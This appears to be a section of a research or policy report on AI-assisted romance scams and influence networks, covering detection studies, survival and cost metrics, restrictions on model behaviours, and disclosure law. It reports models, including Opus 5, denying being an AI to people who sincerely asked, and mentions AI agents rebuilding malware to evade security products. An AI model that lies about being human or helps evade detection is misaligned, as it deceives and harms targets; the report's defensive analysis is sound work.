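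In *PreScam*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict when a scam is about to reach its final stage, such as a request for payment. They used language models to reconstruct 11,573 conversations from reports to the Better Business Bureau. Their best model had an AUC of 83.4%, meaning it had an 83.4% chance of scoring a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, where guessing would give 50%. A rule that only counted how many turns had passed reached 77.6%, so the words added fairly little.

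With thresholds set to allow 10% false alarms, the models gave average warnings of only 1.3 to 2.0 turns. That may be more notice than it sounds, because the turns come from victims' own accounts and one turn could cover several days of chat. False alarms here include warnings that come too early in a real scam, so the 10% rate doesn't measure how often the models would flag an innocent person.

*SCRIPTMIND* trained small models on 571 Korean phone scams in which callers posed as prosecutors, along with examples of legitimate police summonses. The best model was right 98% of the time, compared with 90% for ChatGPT-4o without this training. The paper reports false positives as a share of all cases, but only about half of the cases were legitimate, so the false-alarm rate among legitimate calls is roughly twice the published figure. The corrected rate is about 2% for the best trained model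 and 20% for ChatGPT-4o. Fake prosecutors follow a threatening script, so friendly chats would probably be much harder to classify.

A correct detection helps only if the target acts on it. In the same project, 98 people listened to a staged scam call and rated their suspicion as it went on. At the last stage, the average rating was 4.43 without any warning, 5.63 after a single warning and 5.73 with step-by-step predictions of what the caller would say next. The single warning gave most of the increase in suspicion. *Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification* (2026) describes a chatbot that could give live warnings on LINE, a messaging app.

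### Links between accounts

Links between accounts can expose a campaign whose individual messages all look innocent. Anthropic detected signs of coordination in the French-run network of about 70 false news sites on 11 September 2025, when the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of one another. The operators had registered the domains from France within ten weeks and hosted all the sites on shared infrastructure. They also ran more than 250 commenting accounts, most of which they had created in June and July 2025.

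Each of these clues could have an innocent explanation. Newspapers often print the same agency story within minutes of each other, and unrelated sites can share a hosting company. Even together, the clues could fit a legitimate publisher that owns 70 local papers. This network was deceptive because its sites posed as independent newsrooms and credited their articles to invented journalists.

Anthropic could also trace the sites to a single Claude account, evidence a social platform would not have had. Banning that account cut off the operators' access to Claude but didn't remove the sites or the commenting accounts. Anthropic shared identifying details so other companies could act against those.

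Romance-baiting personas operate mostly in private, so they leave less public text to compare. Platforms would have to link them through devices, photographs or payment details. In the Chen Zhi case, many accounts allegedly shared each phone, which reading the messages would not reveal.

In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) measured how well public posts reveal AI-written campaigns. They added groups of 5 to 20 invented channels to a dataset of real posts from up to 195 Telegram channels, so they knew exactly which channels belonged to a campaign. They published nothing on Telegram. Detectors that looked for identical text, shared links or simultaneous posting worked almost perfectly on campaigns with the pattern they were designed to find, but little better than chance on the others.

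A detector that compared the meaning of posts, even between English and Russian, did much better. It separated every high-volume campaign from the real channels with an AUC of 1.00. With its threshold set to catch 80% of the campaign channels, it wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of the real ones.

The detector had less to compare when campaigns posted less. In the hardest case, a threshold that caught eight of ten campaign channels also flagged 16.6% of the real channels, or about 32 of them, so four out of five flagged channels would have been real. An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would usually have found none from the campaign, even though the AUC was still 0.87. An evaluator should therefore ask for the number of wrongly flagged accounts as well as the AUC.

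The researchers also ran campaigns among simulated channels, all played by one language model, and every detector failed. By the detector's own measure, the simulated channels resembled one another about 40 times as much as real channels did, so the campaign no longer stood out. If language models also play the innocent users in the closed tests of many personas described earlier, the personas could look much harder to detect than they would be on a real platform.

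*TRACE-Bot* (2026) looks at how an account behaves over time and treats regular timing and repetitive sequences of actions as signs that it is AI-driven. *MAG-Bot* (2026) describes a false academic persona that a single language model accepted as human because its writing was fluent and its role coherent. Several models detected the persona by examining behaviour, context and language separately, but this method also wrongly flagged more institutional accounts and tightly managed human accounts.

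### Why most flagged accounts may be real

Suppose that a platform has a million accounts, of which 1,000 are false identities. A detector finds 95% of the false identities and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. It flags 950 false identities and 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990 real people, so only 950 / 10,940, or about 9%, of the flagged accounts are false identities. The share depends heavily on the false-alarm rate:

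| False-alarm rate | Real people flagged | False identities among flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90% |

If a second check had the same error rates but made its mistakes independently, it would leave about 900 of the false identities and 100 of the real people flagged, raising the share of false identities to 90%. In practice, the mistakes would probably overlap. For example, both checks might flag a night-shift worker who sends bursts of messages at 4 a.m.

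The share also depends on where the platform uses the detector. Scams might be far more common than one in a thousand in persistent chats with strangers who claim to have the wrong number. If half of those chats were scams, about 83% of the detector's flags would be correct even if it wrongly flagged 20% of the harmless chats, as Adnan and colleagues' system did in a sample of only ten.

Detectors may make more errors in everyday use than their published error rates suggest. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* warns that testing on randomly chosen accounts can inflate a detector's score, and recommends including ordinary users who post as often as bots do. These users are easy to confuse with bots, and a random sample may contain few of them.

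### Finding one persona and finding the rest

A campaign with many personas has more chances to be caught. If each of 50 personas has an independent 10% chance of discovery, the chance that investigators find at least one is 1 − 0.9^50 = 99.5%. On average, though, they find only five. The other 45 stay active unless investigators can link them to the five they found.

Suppose that finding one persona gives investigators an 80% chance of identifying each of the others. The expected number of surviving personas then falls from 45 to about 9. Linking personas therefore damages this campaign far more than the first discovery does, and a test that reports only whether investigators found "the campaign" would not show this difference.

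Discoveries of different personas may not be independent, because the personas may share a model, a writing style and a team of operators. In the extreme case, investigators would find either all 50 or none. The average number found would still be five, but the chance of finding any would be only 10%. Evaluators should measure how often investigators discover personas together instead of assuming independence.

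### Survival time and cost

**Persona survival time** is the number of days from a persona's first message to a target until a safeguard cuts it off from all its targets. Closing a dating profile doesn't end the count if the conversation has already moved elsewhere. The Kaplan–Meier method can handle personas that are still running when a test ends, as it does for unfinished relationships. Operators may retire personas they expect to lose, so an evaluator should report retirements separately.

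For a long-running scam, the most useful figure is the share of personas that remain undetected until the handover to senior staff. With a 1% risk of detection each day, 57% of personas last eight weeks (0.99^56). With a 3% risk, only 18% do. If a new model let an operator hold five times as many relationships but raised the daily risk from 1% to 3%, the number that reached a handover at eight weeks would be only 1.6 times as high (5 × 0.18 / 0.57).

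**Cost per surviving persona** is the total cost of all the personas a campaign starts, divided by the number that survive to a chosen day. Suppose each persona costs $100 to set up and $5 a day to run. If each has a 1% daily risk of ending, 57% survive eight weeks. The average cost per persona started is $315, because some end early, and the cost per survivor is $315 / 0.57, or about $550. At a 3% daily risk, the average cost falls to $236, but the cost per survivor rises to about $1,300 because fewer survive.

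An extra $750 might ruin a campaign that earns little from each persona, but it would barely affect one that takes $100,000 from a single target. In a profitable scam, losing weeks of trust-building probably matters more than the price of a new account.

Defenders can also try to raise the cost of running a persona. Xing and colleagues designed a system that gives suspected AI scammers long, useless tasks. Over 50 rounds, these tasks increased the text the models processed by 568 to 2,487 times. A human operator who saw the exchange could end it. How much money the system saves potential targets also depends on how much of a scam's budget goes to model use.

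Detection studies such as those by Adnan and colleagues and by Antonakaki and Ioannidis report error rates, not how long personas survive. Platforms could estimate survival from their records of removed accounts, but those records leave out undetected personas, so the average would probably be too short. It would be better to add records from a closed test to a copy of real platform data, as Antonakaki and Ioannidis did with posts, and run the platform's usual detectors on it day by day. Personas from every condition of an uplift test could be tested this way.

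### Privacy and wrongful bans

For conversation-level detection, a platform that scanned every private chat to find the one in a thousand that is a scam would examine the intimate messages of many innocent people. Encrypted apps could scan chats on the user's own phone, but the main version of Adnan and colleagues' detector uses a model with 671 billion parameters, which is far too large for a phone. A version with a 72-billion-parameter model got similar results but took longer to flag scams.

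Checking only the conversations that users choose to submit would be less intrusive. People would mostly submit chats that already worried them, so a larger share of the alarms would be correct. But a target who fully trusts the persona would have no reason to submit the conversation. Organisations could also share the identifying details of accounts they have confirmed are fake, without passing on whole conversations.

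The evidence a platform requires should depend on the action it plans to take. A mistaken warning may briefly worry an innocent person, while a wrongful ban can cut someone off from friends or a new partner. If only 9% of flagged accounts are false identities, as in the earlier example, a mild warning might be reasonable, but automatic bans would remove more than ten real people for every false identity. Platforms should have a person review proposed bans and should let banned users appeal. The share of bans overturned on appeal would still understate the mistakes, because some wrongly banned people never appeal.

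Wrongful flags can also fall mostly on particular groups. In the hardest Telegram case, the detector flagged 30% of channels with alternative views on geopolitics and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. Antonakaki and Ioannidis attribute this to channels resembling one another because they relay the same sources. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that viral trends and shared identities can also make people act alike without any plan.

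People whom a campaign has persuaded are at particular risk of being wrongly flagged. In the simulated version of the Telegram test, some innocent channels repeated the campaign's claims in their own words. In each of two runs, the detector flagged roughly 65 innocent channels, and 11 of them had repeated the claims this way. On a real platform, banning accounts for posting similar text could punish the campaign's victims.

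### When campaigns adapt

A detector's error rate is measured on the campaigns in its test data, and later campaigns may behave differently. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) cites evidence that coordinated accounts adjust their timing and language, and treats a change in an account's behaviour as a possible warning sign. Developers should therefore train a detector on older data and test it on newer data, ideally from a different platform. They can publish the error rates while keeping the exact signals and thresholds private.

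AI may also shorten the time a group needs to recover from detection. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents automatically rebuilt its malware whenever a security product recognised it. In a separate biological research case, an operator regained access to Claude within days of a ban. Both cases are good reasons to measure how long a campaign takes to replace a lost persona as well as how long the persona lasted, although neither involved a romance scam.

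Evaluators could test whether a model helps operators adapt to detection by running a closed test in several rounds. After each round, operators in every condition would learn which personas they had lost and could start new ones. If personas' survival times grew equally in all conditions, the operators would just be learning from experience. If they grew mainly for operators with the new model, the model would be helping them adapt, and a test with only one round would miss that part of its uplift.

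## Deciding which model behaviours to restrict

An instruction not to help scammers is too vague to train a model on, because most of what scammers want from it is ordinary conversation. A developer has to identify specific behaviours, such as denying being an AI, and decide what to do about each. That decision depends on how much the behaviour helps a campaign, what legitimate users would lose without it, whether the model can recognise misuse, and whether scammers could get the same behaviour from an open-weight model.

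Open-weight models limit what any restriction can achieve. In the earlier example, a new model tripled an operator's output and a free open-weight model multiplied it by 2.5. Blocking scammers from the new model would therefore reduce their output from 3 times the original level to 2.5 times, a cut of only one-sixth. The real cut might be larger, because running an open-weight model takes hardware and skill that some teams lack.

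### Will a model admit to being an AI?

Gressel and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 would admit to being an AI when asked. They gave each model the instructions they had written for the AI partner in their seven-day trial, which told it to pose as a human. They then asked each model five questions, 20 times each, in separate sessions. Three questions asked only whether the other party was an AI or a bot. The other two added that the deception was unethical or made the person uncomfortable. None of the models admitted to being an AI in any of the 300 sessions.

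If the sessions were a random sample, zero disclosures in 100 sessions would put a model's true disclosure rate below about 3%. But every session used the same basic instructions, so the test shows only that one set of instructions worked on all three models. The test also had no control, such as the same persona without the instruction to hide being an AI. The researchers reported their findings to Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in August 2025.

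They later tested newer models. Greenberg (2026), in *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans*, reported these results in July:

| Model | Asked simply if it was an AI or a bot | Told that the deception was unethical and to admit it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Never admitted it | Never admitted it |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | Admitted it in fewer than half of conversations | Admitted it |
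| Claude Opus 5 | Never admitted it | Admitted it |

This is some improvement, but mostly for the less natural question. A target with a passing doubt is more likely to ask "are you a bot?" than to make a moral argument. An average could hide this problem, because a model that always disclosed when asked the two questions with a moral or personal appeal, but never when asked the three simple ones, would score 40%.

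Anthropic told Greenberg that the original study didn't reflect its current safeguards. It said it had since added fraud detection systems and a romance-scam test that it runs before every model launch, and that Opus 5 had responded appropriately throughout 97% of the simulated conversations. The researchers replied that this figure probably covers whole scams, including the pitch for a fake investment, while their work concerned the friendly weeks before the pitch. Anthropic could settle this by publishing separate results for contact, trust-building and extraction. A model that recognises only the pitch won't refuse if a human operator takes over before anyone mentions money.

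The 97% figure also doesn't rebut the disclosure result, which the researchers obtained with Opus 5 itself. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude lets businesses give the model a persona with another name and personality, but doesn't let them have it claim to be human when someone directly and sincerely asks. Opus 5 apparently broke that rule every time on the simple questions.

### What a denial is worth to a scammer

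One participant in the seven-day trial asked the AI partner whether it was using AI to write its answers. It said it was typing between work projects, and the participant believed it. According to Greenberg, only one of the 22 participants worked out unprompted that they were talking to an AI. These accounts suggest that a denial can keep a relationship going after someone becomes suspicious, but nobody has measured how often by randomly assigning people to an honest or a lying persona.

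Suppose that 30% of targets ask at some point whether they are talking to an AI, and that 80% of those who get an honest answer leave. If every answer were honest, the campaign would lose 0.30 × 0.80 = 24% of its successes, assuming the targets who ask are otherwise as likely to pay as the rest. Targets who ask may be warier and so less likely to pay, which would make the loss smaller. Some might also stay after an honest answer, since participants in the month-long experiment by Kirk and colleagues grew attached to a model they knew was an AI.

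The restriction matters mainly when a model replies to targets by itself. Operators who paste messages into a chat window can handle the question themselves, and in the interviews this was still the usual way of working.

### Comparing six behaviours

None of the experiments described so far isolates the uplift from a single behaviour, so the ratings below are judgements.

| Behaviour | Likely uplift | Legitimate use at risk | Can the model recognise misuse? | Would open-weight models undo a restriction? | Most useful safeguard |
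|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denying being an AI to someone who sincerely asks | Moderate if the model works alone, otherwise small | Little, apart from agreed fiction and research | Usually | Largely | Refusal to lie |
| Conducting intimate conversations as a supposed human | High | Companion apps and fiction | Rarely from the messages | Partly | Disclosure and account checks |
| Producing personas in bulk | Low | Games, novels and simulated users | Rarely | Almost entirely | Monitoring |
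| Profiling targets' wealth and loneliness | Moderate | Charity, marketing and social care | Often, if the request names a person | Partly | Refusal, with approved exceptions |
| Steering a relationship towards payment | High per target, but people usually do it | Sales and fundraising | Often, with the whole conversation | Partly | Refusal and monitoring |
| Running many accounts | High, mostly from ordinary software | Agencies and customer service | From account records, not chats | Mostly | Usage limits and account checks |

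Intimate conversation has the most potential because it occupies most of a compound's staff. It is also the hardest to restrict by refusal. A model that refused all affectionate role-play would have stopped the dating-app network, but it would also have stopped many honest businesses. A developer could instead ask a company with thousands of romantic personas to show what its users see when they sign up.

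Restricting models from writing personas would protect few people, because scammers can reuse one good life story and a small free model can write it. Bulk requests are a more useful warning sign. A novelist might ask for 50 characters, but would have little reason to ask for a dating profile, phone number and daily message schedule for each one.

Profiling could be more valuable than it looks because it saves operators' time. Suppose half of the 975 targets whom the Myanmar division could hand over each week had savings worth stealing. If better profiling raised the share to three-quarters, the number of such targets handed over each week would rise from about 490 to 730 with no extra time spent chatting. A charity may have good reason to look for rich donors, and a council to look for isolated pensioners, but a request to rank named people by both wealth and loneliness is much harder to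 explain.

The harm is clearest at the payment stage, although the model's role is smallest there because senior staff usually take over. Refusal is still worthwhile at this stage because it stops a campaign from automating the last job done by people. It should depend on the combination of a false identity, a personal relationship and a request for money, since legitimate systems such as shop chatbots also ask for money.

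Running many accounts depends more on phones, software and social platforms than on language, so a developer would learn more from its own account records than from asking the model to judge a single chat.

### Who else a restriction would affect

Fiction is the easiest exception to define. If a user asks a model to play a human detective and later asks the detective whether he is real, the user has already agreed to the pretence. Anthropic's constitution doesn't count such role-play as lying. In a scam, one person writes the persona and another asks whether it is real, so the model should check whether the person asking agreed to the pretence. This test works less well when a scammer pastes both sides of the conversation into one chat, because the model then appears to be helping its own user write a letter.

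Forbidding models to deny being an AI would do little harm to companion apps and customer service. A companion can be affectionate while labelled as a machine, and an airline's assistant can say it is an AI and still change a flight. Banning warmth, or any conversation that ends in a purchase, would harm both kinds of product.

Translation is the hardest case for strict rules. Refusing to translate love letters would stop many couples from communicating, and scammers could go back to ordinary machine translation. A better policy is to let the model translate and to watch for accounts that translate declarations of love to 40 people a day.

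Fraud-awareness training and systems that engage scammers need models to do what these restrictions would forbid. A bank may want an example of a slow, affectionate scam to train its staff. CHATTERBOX, which engages scammers, had to pass as a human victim, and it would have lost conversations if its model had admitted to being an AI every time a scammer asked. Refusing such work would weaken defenders, so they need a way to prove who they are.

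### Safeguards other than refusal

Refusal takes little effort and works immediately, but the model has to detect misuse from what is visible to it. Disclosure doesn't require this because it applies to all users, but its effect depends on where it appears. A target on WhatsApp never sees a label in the developer's own app, but might see the model's honest answer if they ask whether they are talking to an AI and no operator intercepts the reply.

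A usage limit targets full automation. The dating-app network handled about 169,000 messages a day. With a limit of 2,000 messages a day per account, the studio would have needed about 85 accounts. An operator who exchanged 20 messages a day with each of 30 targets would use only 600 and stay under the limit. A large customer-service firm would exceed it, so it would need a way to apply for a higher one.

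Identity checks make those 85 accounts harder to get. Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) describes checks that Anthropic runs through an outside company. But scammers already pay $70 to $100 for a social media profile set up with identity documents. If verified AI accounts cost $100 each, the studio would pay $8,500, a minor expense for a business of that size. The checks would do more if the developer also linked accounts that shared payment details or devices, so that one ban removed many of them. Identity checks also burden honest users who lack documents or don't want to hand them over.

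Monitoring is the only one of these safeguards that can follow a campaign across many chats and weeks, but it reduces privacy and can flag users wrongly. OpenAI describes a scam network whose members changed stories and tactics opportunistically, which is a reason to look for behaviours that recur across scams rather than for one script. Some users in that network also produced material that suggested human trafficking, so a developer that passes cases to the police should tell them that the user may be a victim.

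Trusted access lets a developer restrict a model behaviour for most users while allowing it for approved ones. It would suit researchers, banks and police, who are few enough for the developer to check individually. It works badly for translation or companionship, because millions of people would have to apply.

### What developers' rules cover

Developers already forbid most misuse of the six behaviours. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans scams, fake personas that mislead people about whether they are talking to a human, profiles compiled to support banned activity, and malicious coordination across accounts. The ban on posing as human exempts clearly disclosed fiction. Consumer chatbots must disclose that they are AI at the start of each session or in the interface. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* also bars agents from tracking people's online activity without notification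 or consent.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban deceit, fraud, scams, impersonation and unauthorised profiling of private individuals. They have no general rule requiring chatbots to disclose that they are AI. Services now need OpenAI's approval to resell direct access to its models, and Anthropic bans unauthorised resale. These resale rules are relevant to the dating-app studio, which got Claude through resellers.

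In the retest, Opus 5 still claimed to be human when instructed to, although Anthropic's policy forbids bots that do so. A policy lets the company close an account after it finds the misuse, but doesn't prevent the misuse before then.

The same policies complicate independent testing. OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic requires prior authorisation for attempts to bypass its safeguards. An evaluator who wants to repeat the disclosure test may therefore need permission from the company that makes the model. OpenAI can grant exceptions case by case. The two verification programmes that Anthropic names cover cybersecurity and life sciences, and neither obviously suits someone studying romance scams. A standing arrangement for fraud researchers would make retests much easier.

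Developers also publish frontier safety frameworks, which commit them to testing for the most dangerous capabilities but treat manipulation differently. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and left it to its usage policies and investigations. That September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, for models that could cause severe harm by changing beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Neither version set a threshold for romance fraud. Anthropic uses a threshold called Tier 2 in its simulated campaigns, which concerns influence operations.

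This gap exists partly because the frameworks focus on very large harms. OpenAI's 2025 framework defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Griffin and Mei's tracing implies that about $18 billion a year moves through suspicious accounts worldwide. Even if a model doubled that amount, the total would fall well short of OpenAI's threshold, so romance fraud needs its own threshold in ordinary misuse testing.

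### What disclosure law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires companies that provide AI systems meant to converse directly with people to design those systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The only grace period covered machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. It ended on 2 December 2026, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

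Guidelines from the European Commission (2026) add disclosure details relevant to long scams. One clear notice at the start is usually enough, but companions and other systems that may create emotional attachment will probably need to repeat it. Systems must also disclose what they are whenever someone asks or seems likely to be confused. AI agents must additionally disclose whom they are acting for.

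In *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, the European Commission approved the content of the guidelines but said they would apply only after formal adoption, once all the translations were ready. In *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), which offers 23 language versions, the Commission now describes them as adopted. The duties in Article 50 didn't depend on their adoption.

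This duty would not constrain most scam operators who use AI, even if they obeyed the law. It covers direct interaction with AI, and the guidelines exclude translation tools and replies that a person has properly reviewed and sent. These exclusions cover much of what the 34 insiders told Gressel and colleagues they did. It is less clear whether a gig worker who taps one of three suggested replies has properly reviewed the reply. Under the guidelines, the mere possibility of human review doesn't remove the duty.

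Article 50 of the EU AI Act covers finished chatbots, including open-source ones, but doesn't explicitly cover a model released by itself. Whoever turns the model into a chatbot must make sure it tells people they are talking to an AI, and a criminal will ignore that duty. The law therefore affects scams mainly through the design of commercial products that scammers also use.

Defenders get two partial exemptions. One covers systems that the law authorises to detect or investigate crimes, so a bank running its own chatbot to engage scammers would need to check that it has this authority. The other covers systems used only for scientific research. The guidelines' example is a study of whether people can distinguish an AI from a human in conversation, so trials like the seven-day one could also qualify if an ethics board approves them.

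US rules come mostly from the states. California's bot law, in force since 2019, bans using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. It covers only accounts that are wholly or almost wholly automated, so it also doesn't apply to operators who paste in drafts. A second California law, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbots to identify themselves where a reasonable person might think they were human. Since November 2025, New York has required companion apps to notify users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start and at least every three hours. Utah requires businesses to disclose that they are using generative AI in a consumer transaction if the customer clearly asks. These laws bind the business that runs the chatbot, so like Article 50 they do little to stop a scam compound directly.

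### How strict to be

The first argument for strict rules is that victims can lose large sums and may never recover them, while a wrongly refused user can ask again or use another product. Scammers also use the leading commercial models, even where free alternatives exist. And a developer that waits for the results of a trial lasting several months will have released another model by the time they arrive.

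Supporters of narrow rules can point out that the behaviours with the highest uplift also look the most innocent. A model trained to flag affectionate messages as suspicious would serve lonely people, immigrants writing home and novelists poorly, and it would still translate for a careful scammer. Strict refusals may also drive campaigns to unmonitored models, depriving developers of evidence from their logs.

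Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different behaviours. It makes sense to restrict lying about being human, profiling named people's wealth and loneliness, and asking for money as a persona, since few honest users need a model to do any of these. A developer would do better to allow affection, translation and character-writing, and monitor accounts instead.

### A worked decision

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to bar its model from denying that it is an AI when someone sincerely asks. Before looking at any results, it sets three thresholds. The restriction must reduce successes by at least 10% in campaigns where the model replies by itself, after accounting for free alternatives. It must spoil no more than 1 in 1,000 legitimate persona conversations. The model must also answer honestly at least 95% of the time for each type of question. The developer uses the first two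 thresholds to decide whether to adopt the restriction, and the third to judge whether the restriction is reliable.

Suppose the model now handles all the conversations for the earlier operator, who had 100 relationships and 12 successes. If honest answers reduce successes by 24%, 12 × 0.76 = 9.1 remain. But if a free model that will lie would produce 10, the campaign would switch to it. The restriction would then reduce successes from 12 to 10, or by 17%, which is enough to pass the first threshold.

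For the second, suppose that 5% of legitimate persona conversations include the question and that the model wrongly breaks an agreed fiction in 1% of those. That would spoil 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 of legitimate persona conversations, or 1 in 2,000, which also passes. The developer should adopt the restriction, with exceptions for fiction that the person asking has set up and for approved researchers and defenders.

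A model that behaved like Opus 5 in the retest would fail the third threshold, because Opus 5 never answered the simple questions honestly. The developer should then keep training the model, and shouldn't count the restriction as a safeguard in any estimate of uplift. Showing that the model had improved would take more than the 20 repeats per question that Gressel and colleagues used, because even 20 honest answers out of 20 would be consistent with a true rate as low as 86%. Ruling out a rate below 95% with 95% confidence takes 59 honest answers in a row, preferably gathered using many different sets of instructions.

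The first result depends heavily on how many targets ask. If only 10% did, honest answers would reduce the campaign's successes by 8%, and the restriction would miss the threshold. At least 12.5% of targets would have to ask for the restriction to meet it. A trial with 300 people could estimate a share near 30% to within about 5 percentage points, and could record how many of those who asked then left. Comparing final compliance rates would take far more people, roughly 3,000 in each group to distinguish 12% from 9.1%.

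The developer should repeat the calculation when a better free model appears. If that model produced 11.5 successes instead of 10, the restriction would cut the campaign's successes by only 4%. The developer could then no longer justify the restriction by its effect on fraud, but could still keep it because people are entitled to know what they are talking to. In the EU, most conversational products would have to answer that question honestly anyway.
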